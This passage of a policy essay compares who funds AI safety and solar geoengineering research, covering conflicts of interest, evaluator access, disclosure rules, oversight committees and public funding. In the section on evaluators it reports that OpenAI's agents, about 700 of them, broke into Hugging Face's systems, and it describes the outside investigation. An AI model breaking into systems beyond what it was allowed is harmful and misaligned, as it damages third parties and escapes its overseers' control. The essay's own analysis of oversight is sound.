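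People alarmed about AI have been criticising Anthropic, which fits badly with the claim that their alarm helps the company. On the day before the listing, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatures within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The Center's own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), called Anthropic's plans reckless. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's offices.

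How much this counts against Bass depends on who funds the Center. Open Philanthropy had given it several million dollars by 2024, so taking Moskovitz's money evidently did not stop it from attacking a company he had invested in. But an old grant puts little pressure on its recipient, so the case would be more persuasive if the Center relied on the same money today.

Geoffrey Irving, who signed the statement, is a better counterexample. He is co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient in 2026, one of the largest grants in the field's history. Resolution had at least as much reason as any other grantee to protect the value of Moskovitz's shares. Irving may have signed only for himself, and Moskovitz was publicly criticising Anthropic too, so Irving probably ran little risk of offending his funder. But Moskovitz was telling Anthropic to slow down,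 which also counts against the theory, since it assumes he wanted the company protected.

The financial incentive is also small for any one grantee. Suppose a harsh report lowers the AI company's share price by 1%. The hypothetical foundation with half its assets in the company would lose 0.5% of its assets, and a grantee that would have received $10 million would get $50,000 less. The grantee's staff have much more reason to worry about annoying the programme officer who decides whether they get the $10 million at all.

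None of this rules out a milder bias. People who like Anthropic's founders, or who once worked with them, may give the company the benefit of the doubt without thinking about money. Researchers could test for this by having evaluators grade the same evidence about several companies, first without the companies' names and then with them. The test, which nobody appears to have run, would show whether evaluators with links to Anthropic's investors grade Anthropic more kindly when they see its name.

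A group without financial ties to AI companies isn't necessarily neutral either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing marks to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic. A company that received a bad grade could fairly ask whether the Institute had judged it in advance.

### Who lets the evaluators in?

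After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient, which had granted it about $36.6 million in November 2025. One of METR's two investigators, Ajeya Cotra, had worked for years at Open Philanthropy.

If Coefficient's connection to Anthropic had distorted the investigation, it should have made the investigators too hard on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Their dependence on OpenAI's cooperation would have made them too soft. The influence of the Anthropic connection is a suspicion, whereas METR has described the dependence on OpenAI in some detail.

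METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its work with OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, could remove any non-public information from the report, and commented on drafts. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what the report points out. They also say that they stand by those conclusions, although some of their judgement calls in drafting and negotiating redactions were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

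The report found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, so it was hardly a whitewash. OpenAI was also more helpful than it had to be. It had planned for the investigators to spend two days in its offices, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the investigators' work informed OpenAI's own analysis. But if OpenAI had refused the extra visits, METR could only have complained.

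METR had accepted similar limits in a broader study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its best internal models and to confidential information. A company could drop out without METR telling anyone until the company approved the use of its information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which makes the report less useful for judging which one is behaving worst. The terms were still better than earlier ones, under which companies had to approve certain reports before METR could publish them.

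Evaluators themselves have provided direct evidence that dependence on access affects what they publish. There is no similar evidence about dependence on donors' shares in AI companies. Critics who focus on the shares may be missing the larger problem, which would remain even if every AI safety donor sold its holdings.

Public money wouldn't solve it either. In September 2026 the magazine Business Matters reported that Anthropic had not submitted its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't need Anthropic's money. Two scholars quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal agency that can demand documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR. Such an agency would make evaluators more independent than changing their funders would, although the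 evaluators might then have to worry about offending the government.

Berger defends philanthropy as a stopgap. He told Smith that Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, that government institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that regulators may later hire the people donors are training now. In the meantime, public ratings can give companies a reason to accept outside scrutiny. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index partly because it worked with a range of outside testers.

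### Safety research inside the companies

Most outsiders see only what a company chooses to show them, while its own researchers can study a model during training and perhaps change it before release. In-house teams may therefore prevent more harm than outside evaluators. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. In-house teams can also help outsiders gain access. A member of Anthropic's staff started the exercise in which METR tested the company's internal safeguards, and METR included some of the results in its risk report.

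But their conflict of interest is much larger than any grantee's. In the example above, a harsh report that took 1% off the share price cost a grantee $50,000 of a $10 million grant. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose the same amount personally. The employee's managers, who decide whether the company publishes the research, would probably lose more. An employee who has promised to give most of the shares away has less to lose, but may still want the charities to get as much as possible.

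Many in-house researchers surely report bad news anyway, because they joined to prevent a catastrophe and could earn a good living elsewhere. Coxon gave up shares when he resigned. But a company can change even if these researchers don't. Former employees and others close to Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people. A spokesperson replied that the company was still trying to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

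Donors can't do much about this directly. They can pay outside researchers to repeat the companies' experiments on models that anyone can download, which requires no permission. But the most dangerous behaviour is likely to appear first in models that only the companies have.

### Money on both sides of the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also spend on politics, and they disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes most state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 elections. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

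These sums are not final totals for the campaign, and other donors contributed to both sides. At that stage, opponents of regulation had about six times as much money as Anthropic had given to supporters of regulation. Much of the money from AI donors went to defeating the politicians Anthropic was helping, which is evidence against the view that these donors all push policy in the same direction.

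Anthropic's gift causes problems for safety groups that have no connection to the company. If they support a bill that Anthropic also supports, opponents can describe them as part of its lobbying operation, as David Sacks and Bass do. Steven Adler, who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Some of the recent hostility to the company may come from a wish to show politicians that distinction, as well as from alarm about its plans.

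The election money also gives philanthropists an awkward choice. If a foundation stays out of politics, companies and investors fund most of the debate over how governments should regulate them. If it encourages donors who hold AI shares to spend on politics too, it adds to the impression that everyone in the debate has a financial interest.

### Is Stardust bringing the same problem to solar geoengineering?

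Solar geoengineering has had little of this problem because it has had almost no industry to invest in. Total commercial investment in the field is only about one and a half times what either Simons or Quadrature alone has spent or committed. Even if one of them owned every share in the industry, the holding would be too small to explain its giving.

Nearly all of that investment is in Stardust, which three Israeli physicists founded in 2023. The company is developing a reflective particle to replace sulphur dioxide, as well as equipment to spread and monitor the particles, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). It has hired the law firm Holland & Knight to lobby in Washington for a regulatory framework and possible government contracts. Stardust says its work is research and development, not deployment. Its investors could earn something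 from research contracts alone, but a large return would presumably require some government to start cooling the planet.

At least one donor to solar geoengineering research now has a commercial interest in the result. Chris Sacca, who gave money to Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, also co-founded Lowercarbon Capital, which led a $60 million funding round in 2025 for Stardust, a solar geoengineering company. Harvard's programme began years before Stardust existed, so Sacca can't have supported it to promote the company. But critics of AI safety object to this same combination of giving and investing, and there was no significant example of it in solar geoengineering before 2023.

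Access may become a problem sooner than wealth. Stardust's particle is proprietary, so independent scientists will need samples and data from the company to study how it affects ozone or lungs. Stardust could set conditions much like those that AI companies set for METR, and it might refuse further samples to a laboratory that published unfavorable results. Governments have more leverage over Stardust than over AI companies because Stardust can sell only to governments, while AI companies have millions of other customers and need a government's approval only when the law requires it. Governments could refuse to consider any particle that independent laboratories had not tested.

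Stardust is narrowing the difference between the two fields, but it is far smaller than the AI companies. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its listing and the private share sale alongside it, more than 1,500 times the $75 million Stardust has raised in total. Leading the Future alone raised more in one year than Stardust has in total. Britain's ARIA is spending £56.8 million on research into climate cooling, roughly as much as Stardust has raised, so scientists who want to study the subject without the company's money have another source of funding.

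This could change quickly after a first sale. A government that had used Stardust's particles for years could not simply cancel the contract, because the warming they had masked would return. It would need another supplier with a tested particle and a way to deliver it. Investors would see how valuable this dependence made the company, and if scientists found a problem with the particle, the government could not easily act on it.

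## Which lessons carry over between the fields?

Solar geoengineering researchers have spent more than fifteen years proposing rules about who may fund their work and who should hear about it. AI safety has fewer such rules, but its funders have experimented more with ways of choosing grants. Each field could borrow from the other, though several of these remedies worked only under particular conditions and a few barely worked.

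### A public list of grants

SRM360 labels each payment in its solar geoengineering funding tracker as vetted, estimated or unknown, and asks readers to report mistakes. It made the German correction in 2026 because somebody pointed out the problem.

SRM360's tracker gives supporters and opponents the same numbers to argue about, and both sides can check them. No donor is publicly known to have changed a grant because of it. It is also least useful for identifying donors whose gifts are not public, because SRM360 names individual donors only if their gifts are already widely known.

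A few people can maintain the solar geoengineering tracker because the field is small and most funders answer their questions. AI safety has far more money, but Manifund's list has only 13 grantmakers, one of which supplies most of the total. Getting that funder's figures right would remove most of the uncertainty about the total.

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone and was on track to exceed $1 billion for the year, but its public list showed far less by November. Slow publication may explain the gap, and Manifund's forecast of $1 billion now looks more plausible than the list alone suggested. Manifund could ask Coefficient to confirm its totals, as SRM360 asks the funders it tracks.

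An AI safety tracker would also need to record which funders own shares in AI companies. That is hardly necessary in solar geoengineering, where Stardust is almost the only company worth investing in.

### Gift and disclosure rules

In June 2024, the nonprofit Reflective adopted Harvard's rules against anonymous gifts and fossil-fuel money almost unchanged, including Exxon's score of 25, and credited Harvard in its *Fundraising Policy* (2024).

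It is harder to tell whether the rules have kept anyone out, because the Salata Institute gives only hypothetical examples. The scoring is also lenient in borderline cases. Harvard rejects donors who score more than 10, so someone whose fortune was all in coal (5) but who had a good record on climate (2) could pass, as could someone with slight ties to fossil fuels (2) and no visible interest in the climate (5). The rules are probably more useful as a public commitment than as a way to screen donors.

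In 2018, *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise* made a stricter proposal, recommending that researchers take money only from governments and other funders "fully committed to deep reductions in greenhouse gas emissions". That would have excluded the US government for much of the time since.

The American Geophysical Union (AGU), the largest association of Earth and space scientists, tried to set a common standard in October 2024 with an ethical framework that more than 40 advisers had worked on over two years. The framework calls for complete transparency about public and private funding, and for funders to require independent approval of research with significant risks (AGU, *Ethical framework aims to counter risks of geoengineering research*, 2024). It also recommends keeping funders out of research decisions (Zhang, *American Geophysical Union Proposes Ethics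 for Geoengineering*, 2024). Daniele Visioni, who helped write it, told Zhang that it was a guide and not a set of rules.

Scientists had been writing guides like this since 2009. Three months after the AGU published its version, Talati and colleagues complained that the field still had no established practices on transparency. One obstacle to transparency is the donor-advised fund, which lets donors recommend grants while staying anonymous. About 27 cents of every dollar Americans donate goes into such a fund. Talati and colleagues want recipients to name the original donor and the fund, or to say publicly that they don't know. They also want journals to require pass-through foundations to identify their sources.

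In March 2026 the AGU and three other nonprofits launched a platform to put the principles into practice. One of them is the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), which Talati runs. The platform will include a public portal for funding sources and conflicts of interest, but joining is voluntary, so a company that prefers secrecy can stay out. Britain's ARIA will "work towards" becoming the first institution to adopt the platform's practices, according to DSG's *The Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform*.

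The disclosure rules would transfer well to AI safety and may matter more there, because thousands of Anthropic employees may soon give through donor-advised funds. Publishing every name would be intrusive, but a grantee could report how much of its income came from people who own shares in AI companies.

The exclusion rules would transfer badly to AI safety. If Harvard's score measured ties to AI companies instead of fossil fuels, a foundation with nearly all its wealth in one AI company would get a 5. It would then need a 1 or 2 for its commitment to safety, which many people in the field would give it but David Sacks would not. Exxon's climate record is bad enough that most people would agree on its score, but there is no such agreement on how to score Anthropic's safety record.

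Refusing donations would also cost AI safety much more than it cost solar geoengineering. Solar geoengineering programmes gave up little by rejecting oil money, since there is no sign that oil companies were offering much. A similar ban in AI safety could exclude the OpenAI Foundation, Tallinn and perhaps Moskovitz and Tuna. METR can refuse donations from AI company employees because it has other supporters, but the whole field couldn't do the same without shrinking drastically.

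### The SCoPEx committee

Harvard's balloon experiment, SCoPEx, had the most elaborate oversight of any solar geoengineering project. In 2019 the university appointed an outside committee to advise on whether the experiment should go ahead and under what conditions. The committee designed four reviews, covering finances, scientific and technical merit, law, and public engagement. Talati (2024) says in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* that the committee's guidance covered financial conflicts of interest, but that the project did not use everything the committee produced.

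In 2021 the committee's advice, along with Sámi opposition, led the researchers to call off the equipment test in Sweden. The researchers suspended the project in August 2023, and its principal investigator formally gave it up in March 2024. Harvard expected to use the balloon platform for other stratospheric research, according to *An Update on SCoPEx*, by Shaw and Stock. The committee never had to make a final recommendation on releasing particles. Co-chair Sikina Jinnah and some other members would have wanted more work on public engagement before recommending that the project go ahead, according to UC Santa Cruz (2024).

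In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024), a former chair described what went wrong. The researchers had been planning the experiment for several years before the committee existed, so it could not influence their early decisions. Outsiders saw the committee as an afterthought, or accused Harvard of creating it to justify the project. The committee and the researchers couldn't agree on which of them should consult the public, and the consultation never took place.

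In its *Comment on Proposed Governance Framework for Harvard University’s Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment*, SilverLining objected to the whole approach. It argued that scientists should review small experiments, that public engagement should not directly influence decisions about them, and that governments and larger research programmes should deal with the social consequences of cooling the planet. The argument is reasonable, since a few kilograms of chalk-like dust can't change the climate and it is hard to say who should speak for the world. But the researchers in Alameda began their experiment without first consulting the public, and the city stopped it.

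Visioni told Zhang that projects run by the University of the Arctic and the Australian government consulted communities early and avoided local resistance. This is suggestive evidence at best that early engagement works, because these communities may have been friendlier from the start. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024), in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, conclude that standard or centralised oversight would reduce the tensions they experienced. Such oversight would at least spare each committee from inventing its own procedures.

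The most worrying result was that one of the lead investigators concluded, "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Researchers can choose whether to accept a voluntary committee, and those who accept one may conclude that they would have been better off without it.

The committee also depended on conditions that are rare in AI. Harvard could stop its own professors, the balloon had a launch date, and no competitor was about to launch first. AI companies work on their models continuously, use them internally before release and fear falling behind rivals. They also decide which outside evaluators get access. In carbon removal, companies often pay the firms that verify their projects, and *From Taboo to Assumed* (Hassan and Peterson, 2026) argues that such arrangements tend to produce only the appearance of oversight.

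An oversight committee would fit better at an AI safety foundation. Some safety research involves training a model to deceive people, or testing how well it can hack. A funder could require outside approval of the design before paying for such work, as the AGU recommends for risky climate experiments. ARIA's climate programme already has an independent oversight committee, though Talati, a member, notes that it covers only research ARIA funds.

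Coefficient has been reducing its review of grants to save time. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This is sensible when the money pays for salaries or training, but riskier experiments should have at least one reviewer from outside the foundation.

### Grants to the Global South

The Degrees Initiative has awarded around $2 million since 2018 through its modelling fund for scientists in developing countries, according to its *First of its kind funding programme launches for Global South researchers*. That is only about $13,000 for each of the more than 150 recipients. Degrees has since begun funding social scientists too, starting with nine teams working on subjects such as ethics and public perception. The researchers choose their own questions, and independent peer reviewers help decide who gets the money, according to the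 initiative's *Nine new teams to research the socio-political dimensions of SRM*.

Other funders have started supporting the same scientists, which is a better sign of the research's quality than the number of scientists. Degrees and its partners won £2 million from ARIA in 2025, and researchers who entered the field through Degrees lead five other ARIA projects, according to the Degrees Initiative's *UK’s Advanced Research + Invention Agency funding will support climate data access* (2025). ARIA is funding 22 projects in all. Degrees has also started offering established modelling teams up to £200,000 over 30 months, under the programme described in its *Expansion Grants*.

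Critics doubt that the recipients are as independent as this suggests. Chalmin, who works for campaigners against the technology, argues in *The Degrees Initiative* that institutions in the Global North dominate the initiative's management and influence the research. Chalmin also finds that two-thirds of the modelling studies use worst-case climate scenarios, in which cooling the planet is likely to look most attractive. This choice may be innocent, because a team with a small grant usually has to analyse simulations that a large research centre has already run. But those simulations would then limit what the team could find out, making its freedom to choose a question less valuable than it sounds.

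Degrees tries to address such suspicions by staying neutral about the technology and declaring all its funders. The declaration is useful because the money can pass through intermediaries. According to Open Philanthropy's *The Degrees Initiative General Support* (2021), its $7 million grant went through another charity, Prism the Gift Fund.

AI safety funders could copy the small grants, the free choice of questions and the peer review. Anyone can download fairly capable AI models, so a team in Nairobi or Dhaka could test whether safety training still works in Swahili or Bengali, and it would probably notice failures that a team in San Francisco would miss. But a few companies own the most advanced models, and a small grant doesn't buy access to them. A funder would have to negotiate access for its grantees or pay for a lot of computing. Neutrality would also be difficult, because Degrees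 can be neutral about a technology that nobody uses, whereas an AI safety programme has to start from the view that AI systems can be dangerous.

### Many assessors, few donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's assessors estimate how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do. A computer program then allocates each assessor's budget according to that assessor's own ratings, taking into account what the others are giving. An applicant that one assessor loves can therefore get money even if the others are lukewarm, whereas a committee that averaged its members' scores would probably turn it down.

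The system should be good at finding unusual projects, but there seems to be no published study of whether its grants turn out better than a normal foundation's. The system makes the unilateralist's curse worse. With the same invented error rates as before, a panel of six independent assessors, any one of whom could approve a grant, would fund a harmful project 47% of the time and a good one more than 99% of the time. If two of the six had to agree, those figures would be 11% and 96%.

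For solar geoengineering, this suggests that one enthusiastic assessor should be enough for a modelling study, which can't do much physical harm, but that an outdoor experiment should need at least two. Simons or Quadrature could try this with a small part of their budgets if they were willing to let other people spend the money.

The choice of assessors matters as much as the number. Gates let Keith and Caldeira choose his grants, which led to the "geoclique" complaint. The people working on oversight are also a small group. Talati, for example, served on the SCoPEx committee, contributed to the AGU framework, sits on ARIA's committee and runs one of the organisations behind the new platform. A solar geoengineering panel would need climate scientists from outside the field and some open sceptics. AI safety has more people to choose from, but many of them have worked for one another.

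### Recruiting donors and building large funders

The forerunner of the Degrees Initiative was running out of supporters in 2015, but by 2024 the initiative had at least five. Its *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024* (2024) welcomes Quadrature and two American philanthropies, Crankstart and the Navigation Fund, alongside the LAD Climate Fund and Open Philanthropy, and says this mix fits the initiative's goal of drawing support from different institutions and regions. Solar geoengineering has therefore recruited donors without an industry that was making its employees rich.

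Coefficient Giving is preparing for a much larger influx of donors. It encourages grantees to expand now so they can use the new money well when it arrives. For example, it has approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That is more than twice what it gave Epoch over the previous four years.

Organisations need time to hire, so there is a good case for expanding before the new donors arrive. But in the meantime, the grantees become more dependent on Coefficient. If AI shares fell before those donors arrived, an organisation that had tripled its staff would have a much bigger funding gap than if it had stayed small. Coefficient could reduce this danger by promising to wind down its support slowly. Solar geoengineering can't count on a similar influx of donors, so its organisations should be more careful about expanding in anticipation of one.

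Some AI safety donors would like several large funders instead of one. Solar geoengineering already has roughly this arrangement with Quadrature and Simons, but both favour physical science, so the field has gained less variety than it might have. Two new AI safety funders could easily compete to support the same research groups unless they had different remits.

### Public money

Britain is a good comparison because one agency, ARIA, funds both fields. It has budgeted £56.8 million for climate cooling and announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to give mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute also announced £8.5 million in grants for research on AI's risks to society, and its pooled fund for alignment began with £15 million in 2025.

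The climate money helps make Britain the largest public funder of solar geoengineering. The three AI budgets total about £83 million (roughly $112 million) over several years, and Coefficient gave around three times that in 2025 alone. A programme large enough to transform solar geoengineering is therefore a modest addition to AI safety funding, although the AI Security Institute also employs its own researchers.

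Whether public money reduces concentration depends on whether it adds to private money or replaces it. Coefficient gave AI safety $409 million in 2025. If a government had given that money instead, the Herfindahl index would have been the same, about 5,400. If a government had added $252 million to Coefficient's money, Coefficient's share would have fallen from 72% to 50% and the index to about 3,500.

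Britain's arrival has barely changed the concentration of solar geoengineering funding. Among the largest funders, adding government commitments to philanthropic ones from 2026 onwards lowers the concentration index only from about 2,000 to about 1,900, because Britain becomes the biggest funder, with 32% of the total.

Public funding itself has become far more concentrated. SRM360 expects only $397,000 from the US government from 2026 onwards. These shares come from its figures before the German correction:

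| Government | Share of public money through 2025 | Share of public commitments from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30% | less than 1% |
| Australia | 26% | none announced |
| United Kingdom | 17% | 94% |
| All others | 27% | about 6% |

The index for public money rises from about 2,000 to about 8,800. Without the disputed German money, the earlier figure would be about 2,400. Some governments set their budgets yearly, so others may still contribute, but for now one policy change in London could end nearly all the public funding that researchers know is coming.

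The American retreat shows that a government can withdraw support for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the research. Private donors and Britain kept the field going. If American researchers had persuaded their government to replace the donors, as many people would have preferred, they would now be worse off. AI safety faces the same risk in any country where one administration sets up a programme and the next may dislike it.

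One advantage of public money, which foundations can't easily copy, is that citizens can argue about it. Talati points out that ARIA answers to elected officials and has received formal requests for environmental information, and that prominent scientists have publicly criticised it for funding outdoor experiments at all. Stardust, by contrast, attracted little attention until recently. However, ARIA deliberately gives its programme directors a lot of freedom, so a public programme can still depend heavily on one person's judgement.

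Public money can also come with private influence. The AI Security Institute's alignment fund started with contributions from Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. These contributions make the fund larger, but a researcher who wanted funding free of AI companies' involvement would not find it there.

### Comparisons that others have made

No published study appears to compare who funds solar geoengineering with who funds AI safety. Writers have compared the technologies or the campaigns around them, but have mostly left out the funding.

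*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate advocate, draws five lessons for AI safety from the climate movement. It warns against treating one threshold as a cliff edge, dismissing adaptation as surrender, writing off China, and relying on facts and fear to persuade people. The fifth lesson is that a crisis rarely brings change without a movement to demand it. The essay cites a survey by Anthropic in which 64% of people worried about losing jobs to AI and only 27% about AI systems going rogue.

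The last two lessons are about what donors fund. In AI safety they have mostly paid for experts, and a broader movement might have made Biden's executive order harder to revoke. But a movement that depends on one billionaire is easy to dismiss as fake, so donors who want a broader movement would do better to help groups that already have paying members, such as trade unions or parents' organisations.

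The essay also explains where its comparison fails. Billions of people cause climate change, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI. Restraint is also much harder to argue for with AI, because it might bring benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that nobody claimed for fossil fuels.

DSG has been drawing lessons in the other direction. Its series on other technologies, introduced in *When Governance Lags*, covers gene editing, carbon removal and AI. In the carbon removal essay, Hassan and Peterson return to the ocean iron fertilisation experiments, which Bodansky and Parker had used to argue that research can reduce enthusiasm for a bad idea. Hassan and Peterson instead blame the loss of enthusiasm on a lack of oversight, especially in 2012, when the entrepreneur Russ George dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off Canada without meaningful scientific review. Both explanations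 could be right, since officials can be put off by disappointing results as well as by a scandal.

DSG's *SRM Governance Horizons* comes closest to addressing funding. It argues that investment and ownership can set a technology's direction before the public knows there is anything to discuss, and that this direction is then hard to change. The argument fits AI well, because AI companies were worth hundreds of billions of dollars before most governments had any rules for them. Solar geoengineering has only one substantial company, so governments could still set conditions with little difficulty.

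### The lessons side by side

| Lesson | Evidence | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From solar geoengineering to AI safety** | | | |
| Publish a tracker of all known grants | Critics found an error and SRM360 corrected it; no known effect on donors | Yes | A few funders supply most of the money, but the tracker should also list their AI shares |
| Disclose original donors | Many recommendations since 2009, little consistent practice | Yes | AI company employees are likely to give through donor-advised funds |
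| Refuse money from the industry concerned | Reflective copied Harvard's rules; no public case of a refusal | Only for some groups | AI wealth supplies too much of the field's money |
| Appoint an outside committee for risky experiments | SCoPEx's committee helped to stop one test but started too late | To funders, but poorly to companies | A funder can withhold a grant; companies have rivals and control access |
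| Give small grants to researchers in the Global South | More than 150 scientists funded; ARIA later backed some of them | Partly | Downloadable models are cheap to study, but the most advanced ones are closed |
| **From AI safety to solar geoengineering** | | | |
| Let many assessors spend one donor's money | Dozens of people share the decisions; no study of the results | Yes, for modelling and social science | Outdoor experiments need more than one approval, and the pool of independent assessors is small |
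| Recruit outside donors | Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025 | Partly | Degrees has done it on a small scale, but no wave of new wealth is coming |
| Build several large funders | Mostly plans so far in AI safety | Already in place | Quadrature and Simons protect against losing one donor, but both favour physical science |
| **For both fields** | | | |
| Add public money | Britain funds both; the US has nearly stopped funding solar geoengineering | Yes, if it adds to private money | Replacing one donor with one state leaves the field just as dependent |
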